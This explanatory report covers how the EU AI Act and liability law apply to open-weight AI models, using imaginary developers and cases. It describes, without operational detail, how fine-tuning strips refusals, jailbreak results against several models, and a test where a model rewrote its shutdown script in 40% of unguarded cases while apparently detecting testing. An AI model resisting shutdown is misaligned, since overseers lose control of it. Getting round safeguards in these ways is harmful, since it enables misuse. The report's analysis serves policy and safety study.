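# Accountability for open-weight AI models under the EU AI Act

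## What is an open-weight model, and who can be held to account for one in the EU?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Many developers instead offer closed models, keeping the weights private and letting people use the model only through a service. The European Union regulates both kinds under the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Other European and national laws determine whether a person harmed by an AI product can claim compensation.

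The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, block an account or take the model offline. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do none of this to the copies on other people's machines. If one of those copies contributes to harm, the developer may be the only company anyone can find, even though it had no way to intervene.

### Weights, further training and access

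A language model converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with its weights in a very long calculation to produce the next fragment of text. Image models work in a broadly similar way. The weights are set during training, which happens in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer runs a huge body of text or images through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the output closer to the examples. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, handle medical vocabulary or refuse to help with crimes. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, including for purposes the developer never intended.

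The AI Act's model rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind the courts, identify these models partly by the amount of arithmetic used in training. This is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a lot of data takes roughly that much computing. The test is only indicative, and a model that took ten times as much computing but can only transcribe speech is not covered. Stricter rules apply to systemic-risk models,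 which are the most capable models and those with the greatest reach.

People access a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the user sends a question or a picture over the internet, the developer's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. Other companies' software can connect through an application programming interface (API), but the weights stay with the developer. With a download, the user copies the weights, often from a public repository, and runs them on a computer of their choice, and the developer does not see how they are used. The European Commission (2025) considers that either route places the model on the EU market, and that a commercial developer that charges nothing is still supplying it.

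Some arrangements fall in between. The developer of a closed model may let customers train it further on their own examples through its service, while keeping the weights on its own servers. The Commission would decide case by case whether the customer or the developer has modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

"Open-weight" is a wider term than "open-source". To count as free and open-source under the AI Act, a model needs a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and its developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A model that anyone can download under a research-only licence is therefore open-weight but not open-source. Developers of open-source models outside the systemic-risk tier are exempt from some documentation duties. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to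 Know about the EU AI Act*, notes that a developer who charges for a model or otherwise monetises it loses the open-source exemptions, although putting it in an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation. Many people in software would want a stricter definition than the Act's. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls it minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. For victims, the wider open-weight category is more useful, because a restrictive licence does not let the developer recall copies that people have already downloaded.

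### From the developer to the victim

The AI Act normally treats a model's developer as its "provider". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as the person or company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based outside the EU, for example in California or Hangzhou.

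Next comes the hosting site, the repository from which people download the weights. If a developer uploads its model to a site that someone else runs, the European Commission regards the developer as the provider. The Act does have a role called "distributor", but the definition covers AI systems and leaves out models, so a site that stores nothing but weights seems to have no named role in it. (Other EU law, in particular the Digital Services Act on online intermediaries, may still apply to the site.)

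The AI Act distinguishes throughout between models and AI systems. A model is a component. Before most people can use it, someone has to add an interface, instructions, and perhaps filters and links to other software, which makes it an AI system. A company that does this with another developer's model is a system builder. It becomes the provider of the system, while the developer remains the provider of the model. A downstream modifier changes the model itself, for example by training it further. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider in its own right only if the change is significant, and it accepts that few modifications currently meet its test.

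The deployer is the person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, such as a clinic or an employer. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so an end user, such as a patient typing symptoms into an app or someone running a downloaded model at home, is usually not a deployer. Criminal law and ordinary liability law still apply to end users. Article 3 does not define a term for the last party, the victim, who may never have used the model or dealt with anyone in the chain.

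One company can hold several of these positions. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own closed model is the provider of both the model and the system, and it usually knows who its customers are. With an open-weight model, the same positions can be split among strangers in different countries, some of them anonymous, with no contract between them.

### Two kinds of accountability

Someone can be "held to account" in two ways. A regulator can enforce legal duties and punish a breach, even if no one has been harmed. A victim can sue for compensation for a loss.

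The European Commission regulates general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Under *Article 101* in the Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrective measures.

Supervision of the finished systems is more divided. Under the AI Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July 2026 (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), the AI Office generally also supervises a system if the same corporate group made both it and the general-purpose model inside it. If a start-up builds an app on someone else's model, a national authority normally supervises the app. This split matters more for open-weight models because other companies so often build on them. National preparations have been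 slow. According to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

None of this compensates victims. Fines that the AI Office imposes over AI systems go into the EU's general budget, and Article 101 does not provide for sharing a model provider's fine with the people harmed. Anyone may complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach in its area, as 高 also describes, and a complaint may well start an investigation, but it will not bring the victim compensation.

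Three sets of rules apply. The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, and regulators enforce it. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets individuals claim against the manufacturer of a defective product, and it now expressly counts software as a product. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. National negligence law, which the directive leaves in place, covers claims that do depend on carelessness, and it differs between member states. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make proof easier in such fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025, as an article published by Chambers recounts.

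The two kinds of accountability can apply separately. A provider might pay a large fine for breaking a documentation duty even if it harmed nobody, or meet every duty in the AI Act and still owe damages to someone its product injured. The two are also connected, because a court will presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to guard against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. An accountability gap exists when both fail, so that nobody able to prevent the harm or pay for it owes a duty that a regulator or a victim can enforce. Whether open-weight models create such a gap, and how large it is, depends on the details of each law.

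### When the rules apply

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban, with conditions, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 9 December 2026 | The new product liability rules, for products marketed from that day |
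| 2 August 2027 | The general-purpose duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for systems in sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

The dates for general-purpose models come from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Omnibus set the two high-risk dates and added the ban on sexual images. The high-risk rules were previously due in August 2026 and August 2027. Osborne's April 2025 guide gives those earlier dates, which were correct at the time, and some papers from 2026 still repeat them.

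The new product liability directive originally covered products marketed "after 9 December 2026". A correction in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December", so the directive now also covers products that go on sale on 9 December.

### Two developers and three cases

Comparing two imaginary companies, Opal and Cobalt, makes it easier to see what openness changes. Each has a language model and an image model. Opal's models have the same weights as Cobalt's, and all of them have been trained to refuse criminal and sexual requests. Opal publishes its weights on a hosting site, free of charge, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. Cobalt keeps its weights on its own servers, sells access, filters inputs and outputs, and logs each customer's requests. Both companies do business in the EU and release their models in January 2027, when the new product liability rules will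 apply but the high-risk rules will not. The harms in this example occur later that year.

In the first case, a start-up builds a medical triage app on the language model, adding its own instructions and interface without changing the weights. A chain of clinics offers the app to its patients, who describe their symptoms and get advice on whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or stay at home. A 52-year-old woman reports pressure in her chest and an aching jaw. The app tells her that the likely cause is muscle strain and that she should rest. She is having a heart attack. She reaches a hospital eleven hours later and survives with permanent heart damage. In the Opal version, the start-up runs downloaded weights on rented servers. In the Cobalt version, its app sends every question to Cobalt's service.

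In the second case, a criminal group attacks a hospital's computers. It uses the language model to find a weakness in the network and write the program that locks the patient records. The hospital refuses to pay a ransom and works on paper for nine days. It loses several million euros, and one patient suffers a lasting injury after the hospital has to postpone their operation. The police never identify the attackers. If the model is Opal's, the group first trains it further to remove its refusals, then runs it entirely on its own machines. If the model is Cobalt's, the group opens accounts under false names and splits the job into requests that each look harmless.

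The third case concerns sexual images. A hobbyist downloads Opal's image model, trains it further on several thousand pornographic pictures and puts the modified weights on the hosting site under a pseudonym. A man who has never had contact with the hobbyist downloads them. At home, he uses holiday photographs from a former colleague's social media account to make realistic sexual images of her, then posts them where her employer and family find them. She develops depression, which a doctor diagnoses, and leaves her job. Cobalt's weights can't be downloaded, so in the nearest equivalent case a customer gets similar training pictures past the checks on Cobalt's further-training service and sells the man access to the modified model, which stays on Cobalt's servers.

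## Why does releasing the weights leave a developer with less control over misuse?

Cobalt has more control than Opal because every request has to go through Cobalt's servers. If Cobalt finds out that a customer is selling access to a modified image model, it can close the account and delete the model from its servers. Opal can ask the hosting site to take down the hobbyist's upload, but it can't reach the copy on his computer, and it has no list of the other people who downloaded one.

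### Which controls survive a download

| Control | Cobalt, which keeps its weights | Opal, once someone has downloaded its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Can ask customers who they are and turn some away | Has no say over who runs a copy |
| Usage logs | Can record requests and look for patterns | Sees nothing |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Runs them on its own servers, where customers can't switch them off | Can publish a filter with the weights, but users decide whether to run it |
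| Bans | Can block an account | Can't stop a copy from running |
| Patches | Can change the model for every customer at once | Can publish a better version, but old copies keep working |
| Withdrawal | Can take the model offline | Can delete its own upload, but not other people's copies |
| Refusals learned in training | Stay in place unless Cobalt offers further training | Travel with the weights, but users can train them away |
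| Licence or contract terms | Can enforce them by closing the account | Has to discover the breach, identify the user and go to court |

The first six controls only work if users have to go through the developer to reach the model. This matters most when someone discovers a weakness after release. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI describes a single fixed piece of text that could get DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to answer many different harmful requests. The developer of a closed model could block that text as soon as it heard about it, but the text keeps working on downloaded copies for as long as people keep them.

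Licence terms are a weak substitute for the control a developer loses by releasing the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, as of January 2026, and found that only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy. The count leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, almost a fifth of the sample, because neither their descriptions nor their licences refer to Alibaba's usage policy. About 61% of the models had permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room for restrictions on use. Even a binding policy is hard to enforce if the developer can't see what people do with the model. For example, Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, but according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025),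 the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models anyway.

Other companies can apply some of the controls that the developer loses. Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company that runs the weights for them, and that company can check accounts, keep logs and block customers. In the triage case, the start-up can log and filter its patients' questions whether it uses Opal's model or Cobalt's. Nobody there is trying to evade a safeguard, so the start-up loses much less by choosing Opal. But it does lose automatic fixes. If Opal publishes a version that is better at recognising heart attacks, the start-up has to notice and install it. In the ransomware case, nobody outside the criminal group has any of these controls, because the group runs the model on its own machines.

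A developer has full control until it publishes the weights, and some now use that period more carefully. The Chinese developer Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now approves open-weight releases separately from hosted ones. Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them for every user.

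### Why later uses are hard to predict

Opal can test its model before release, but people will then use many altered versions of it in settings Opal has never seen. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises developers to assess a range of possible variants. Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, produced the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

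Further training is the most obvious way to change a released model, and it can weaken safeguards by accident as well as on purpose. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary, harmless training examples made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A company that trains Opal's model on its own customer correspondence could make the model less safe without intending to or noticing.

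Tools change what a model can do even if the weights stay the same. With a web browser, a model can look up facts it never learned, and with command-line access it can run the programs it writes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI trained its own open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Users can also merge the weights of two models into one, or divide a job among several models so that none of them handles a part that looks harmful. Tests of one model on its own would miss some of these uses.

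Redistribution also weakens a developer's control. Removing safeguards from a very large model takes skill and computing power, but once one group has done it and uploaded the result, people with no technical knowledge can download it. Nobody keeps a complete record of where the copies go, and the original restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), and free software lets people run compressed versions on ordinary computers.

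All this makes individual uses hard to predict, but a developer can still predict the general kinds of misuse. Opal cannot know that a particular group will attack a particular hospital in 2027, but it can be fairly sure that someone will remove its model's refusals, because people have done this to many earlier models and posted the results. Negligence law determines how specific a developer's foresight has to be before a court holds it responsible.

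### Tests with and without guardrails

Several experiments suggest how much protection comes from a developer's servers and how much from the model itself. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the two most directly. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. The testers sent requests to the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails (protective measures around the model).

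In one test, the model could rewrite the script that would shut it down, and it did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The test concerns loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators, and has little bearing on misuse by criminals. In tests of this kind, Concordia also found frequent signs that the model detected it was being tested, so the percentages may not reflect its behaviour in ordinary use.

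The results on deliberate attacks are more relevant to misuse. When the testers tried to talk the model out of its refusals, adapting their attempts as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails recovered much of the lost protection, at least in some areas, improving resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

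Someone who downloads the weights and adds nothing is in much the same position as Concordia's testers were without guardrails. A determined attacker can go further by retraining the model, whereas the testers only sent it requests. The scores without guardrails therefore probably understate what Opal's criminals could get.

Other tests have also found weaker safeguards in open-weight models, though most of them compare different developers as well as different methods of release. The US standards agency NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Differences in how the companies trained their models probably explain much of that gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*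 reports that an open GLM model from Z.AI refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given by the research organisation SaferAI. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot test of terrorist misuse, found that open-weight models modified to remove refusals had almost no guardrails left.

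### Can a safeguard last after release?

Opal would be in a much better position if it could build safeguards into the weights that users could not remove. Most attempts to do this have failed. Developers usually add safeguards late in training, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge, and a little more training can bring that knowledge back.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous information about biological threats. They removed documents related to these threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Their simplest filter looked for suspicious terms and removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Another version ran some of the flagged documents through a small AI classifier and restored those it classified as harmless.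 The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much hostile training as the existing methods the team tested against them, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer. Ordinary training on encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the competing safeguards.

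The filtered models could still use the answer to a question when the researchers gave them a passage containing it. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both further training and supplied information. The tests also used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

The amount of filtering seems to matter. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had no such cut, and the two did about equally well in biology. OpenAI may have left enough material for the model to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly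 all of it.

Filtering seems less likely to help in the hospital case. The knowledge needed to find a flaw in a network is largely the same knowledge needed to repair it, so a model without that knowledge would be a poor programmer's assistant. In the image case, the hobbyist supplies the missing pictures himself. Filtering looks most promising for narrow subjects that few legitimate users need.

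By late 2026 there was still no general solution. Tse and colleagues rank filtered training data among the most durable defences available, and note that methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge often hide it rather than remove it. More recently, researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer can withhold at release, but they have shown this only at small scale. Others propose encrypting the weights so that the model runs only with permission, but nobody has yet demonstrated this on a leading model. Some evaluation methods can also make a safeguard look more durable than it is, so a developer's report that its own safeguard survived testing deserves some caution.

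### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that can't make its safeguards last can estimate how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own methods.

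After the first stage, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and lost little general ability. For biology, the team added specialist data and trained the model to use a web browser. For hacking, the team trained it on 264 security puzzles that require breaking into a program or system to find hidden text. The team then compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models.

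In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. In separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. The hacking training achieved very little. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety group concluded that even with this training, the model did not reach the "High" risk level in biology, chemistry or hacking.

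This test is much more useful for an open release than counting the original model's refusals, although OpenAI was judging its own product and had an interest in releasing it. The researchers also acknowledge that better data or tools might have produced a more dangerous model. The result applies to one model in August 2025, and open-weight models have become far better at hacking since then.

### What is known about real misuse

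In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety. The record for 2026 is worse, mainly in cybersecurity.

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the US House Homeland Security Committee in a 2026 investigation of Chinese AI. DeepSeek offers both downloads and a hosted service, so the use of its model doesn't by itself prove that the attacker ran downloaded weights. The committee also has a reason to stress the case, because it wants the United States to rely less on Chinese models.

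On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI, often with software originally written for testing a company's defences. The agency said the attacks cost little because attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide unauthorised access to other companies' hosted models. The agency did not say how many attacks relied on each source. It added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. One of the tools it named, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

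Other well-known statements are forecasts, not documented incidents or observations. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts were seeing many more software flaws come to light but not yet a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Neither forecast is specific to open-weight models.

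We also can't tell from the available record whether open or closed models cause more harm. Cobalt can search its logs for criminals and publish what it finds. Opal has no logs, so misuse of its model is usually discovered only if investigators recover the attacker's software or someone admits to using the model. A simple count of known cases would therefore probably miss more open-weight cases than closed ones. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many people use each kind of model, which nobody knows for downloaded copies.

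### How much risk does openness add?

Defenders of open release argue that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning what an attacker can do with it beyond what the same attacker could already do with existing open models, closed services and ordinary sources such as search engines. They object to using a world in which criminals have no AI as the baseline. If Cobalt's service would have helped the criminal group just as much, Opal's release did not make the attack on the hospital possible, although it may have made it cheaper or harder to detect.

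There is good evidence that controls on closed models can also fail. FAR.AI found hundreds of reusable ways round the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as The Next Web also reports. Account checks can fail on a large scale too. According to the House committee, US investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American closed models. Gomes adds that closed developers recreate part of the open-weight problem when they let customers train a model through an API. He cites an experiment in which researchers undermined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way for less than $0.20. Cobalt's further-training service has the same weakness, although Cobalt can close it once it notices.

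Gomes also argues that restrictions on open models may push people towards foreign providers and informal channels that are harder to supervise. His evidence is indirect and comes mostly from the smuggling of restricted computer chips and from a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would do so if a developer withheld a model's weights.

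Added risk is hard to measure. Wallace and colleagues found that at least one existing open-weight model matched or came close to the original gpt-oss on most of their biology tests, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. But they had not given the other models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get from those models and overestimated the risk gpt-oss added.

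A bigger problem is that the comparison changes with every release. Each new open model may be only slightly more capable than the last, but ten in a row add up to a large gain in capability for attackers. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend also assessing a model's absolute danger. Tse and colleagues go further and would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because nobody can withdraw an open model.

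It also matters whether attackers can use the models being compared. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models overall (CAISI, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks at hacking alone, testing open models on both separate skills and complete attacks in simulated networks. The lag can be shorter in a single field. The House committee describes a September 2026 report from an American developer that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete hacking tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Zhipu's model may have added little to what AI could do, but it let ordinary criminals download a much more capable hacking tool than they could before.

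The argument from added risk remains strong for many other models. Concordia found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five risk areas it tested, so an attacker who wanted the most capable model could already have downloaded a better one.

### What people gain from open weights

Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines to search for flaws or investigate an attack, without sending details of their weaknesses to another company. The hospital in the second case might well want to do this. Researchers can examine the weights and the calculations inside the model, which some safety research requires and an ordinary API doesn't allow. They can also check a developer's claims and repeat its tests. O'Brien and colleagues relied on this kind of access, and they published their own models so that others could continue the work.

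The House committee examined American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models through document requests and briefings from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. It found that firms chose the models for their low prices, good performance and freedom to adapt them. A clinic can run an open-weight model on its own premises and keep patients' symptoms there. Developers can adapt a model to a language with few speakers, which a large supplier may not consider worth the effort. For countries without the computing power to train a leading model, Gomes sees downloadable weights as one of the few routes to AI that doesn't depend on a foreign service. The size of the economic benefit is less certain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models specifically and had to infer it from research on open-source software and open science.

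Some of these benefits come directly from the developer's loss of control. The triage start-up may have to rebuild its app if Cobalt raises its prices, goes bankrupt or withdraws its model, but it would still have a working copy of Opal's model if Opal did the same.

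## Which AI Act duties does an open-source release remove?

If Opal's models count as free and open-source and stay below the systemic-risk tier, Opal is exempt from two of the four duties that the AI Act places on providers of general-purpose AI models. It also doesn't need to appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. Cobalt, which keeps the same weights on its own servers, has to meet all four duties and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. These duties concern documents and contact with regulators, and Article 53 doesn't require either company to stop people from misusing its models.

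### The four duties in Article 53

*Article 53* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform system builders, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The technical documentation is a file for regulators that describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It also covers the model's architecture, its data, and the computing power and energy used, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on its guidelines. The developer doesn't have to publish the file, but the AI Office can ask for it, including on behalf of a national authority.

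The information for system builders goes to companies that want to put the model into their own products. It covers the model's intended tasks and permitted uses, its limits, the tools needed to integrate it, and where the training data came from. Cobalt has to offer this information without being asked and keep both sets of documents up to date.

The copyright policy sets out how the developer will comply with EU copyright law. It must include a way to detect and respect the "opt-outs" that authors and publishers use to exclude their works from text and data mining. The developer must also publish the training-data summary, using the AI Office's template.

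Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to developers who build the models into their systems. Providers must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and they must cooperate with the Commission. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Representatives, components and finished systems

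Three other provisions give open-source developers some relief. One is Article 54(6), which exempts providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. In the edition published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Article 54 places that duty on providers based outside the EU. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

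Article 25(4) gives open-source suppliers a narrower exemption. It requires a company that makes a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes general-purpose AI models from that exemption. It would therefore cover a free tool for cleaning up audio but not Opal's language model.

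If the triage app counts as high-risk, the start-up could therefore use Article 25(4) to ask for information that Article 53(2) lets Opal withhold, but only once the high-risk rules apply. The AI Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching the duty. It is unclear how a developer should reach written agreements with thousands of strangers who have downloaded its weights. Standard terms published with the model might be enough, but nobody has tested this.

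Article 2(12), as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts finished AI systems released under a free and open-source licence from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under the banned practices in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception "surprisingly limited". Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that the user is dealing with AI, and systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output. Most apps built on a language or image model fall into at least one of these groups. For example, a free chatbot from Opal would still have to tell users that it is AI.

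### What counts as free and open-source

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set conditions on the licence, on payment and on what the developer publishes.

A provider loses the open-source exemptions if its licence withholds any of the rights to obtain, use, change or share the model. Forbidding commercial use or redistribution disqualifies it, as does requiring an extra licence from companies with more than a certain number of users. The provider may still insist on being credited and require modified versions to carry similar terms. It may also ask users to verify their identity for security reasons, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

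Safety restrictions are harder to judge. The guidelines say that a licence should not restrict use beyond crediting and sharing terms, but they allow proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using a model to make biological weapons would probably be allowed. "Responsible AI" licences are less certain because, according to CEPA's *The AI Kill Switch*, they usually contain about 13 restrictions, including bans on defamation and disinformation.

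The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, is stricter here. Chae and colleagues point out that licences meeting its definition can't restrict fields of use at all. Its separate definition for AI also calls for the complete code used to train the model and detailed information about the training data, as Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* explains. The AI Act's exemption doesn't require developers to release either the training code or this information about the data.

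The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as charging for a model. A developer loses the exemptions if commercial users pay while academics don't, if users have to buy support, or if the model is available only on a website that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. A developer also loses them by requiring users' personal data, unless the data is used only for the model's security. Optional paid services are allowed, so Opal could probably sell a hosted version of its language model and keep the exemptions, as long as the weights remained free to download. Recital 103 of the Act also mentions an exception for transactions between microenterprises.

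Finally, the information published with the weights has to cover what kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and can't do, and how to build it into a system.

Many public models may not meet the conditions for the open-source exemption. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that about two-thirds of the three million models on Hugging Face had a description page in September 2026, counting pages with nothing useful on them. It also cites earlier research in which only 37.8% of models declared a licence in machine-readable form. But most uploads are small or lightly modified models whose publishers have no general-purpose duties to be exempted from, so these figures don't measure how many providers wrongly rely on the exemption.

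### Two licences compared

Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. Anyone can use, change and redistribute these models, even commercially, if they keep the required notices. These terms meet the Commission's licence test. To qualify for the exemptions, each Qwen model would also have to meet the conditions on payment and publication and stay below the systemic-risk tier.

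Meta's Llama licence does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption because it places commercial restrictions on companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a figure given in *EU AI Act + Open-Source Models*. That guide calls the licence "borderline", but the Commission lists this kind of user cap as a disqualifying term, however few companies are large enough to reach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that Llama is not usually considered open source, partly because Meta doesn't release the training code. The missing code would not rule out the exemption under the AI Act. Because of the licence, Meta has the full set of provider duties for Llama, even though anyone can download the model.

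Many other developers write their own licences. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that leading releases still use custom "open-weight" or "community" terms, so a system builder has to read each licence.

The Commission describes open-source licensing as a use of copyright, but Chae and colleagues note that courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which may lack a human author. If copyright doesn't protect them, some licence terms may be hard to enforce. Llama would presumably still fail the Commission's test, which depends on what the licence permits.

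### Duties by type of model

The first three columns cover models without systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* reaches the same conclusions about which duties in Articles 53 and 54 apply to open-source models, both with and without systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed | Open-source | Open-weight but not open-source | Systemic-risk, open or closed |
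|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for system builders | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written agreement with makers of high-risk systems, once those rules apply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
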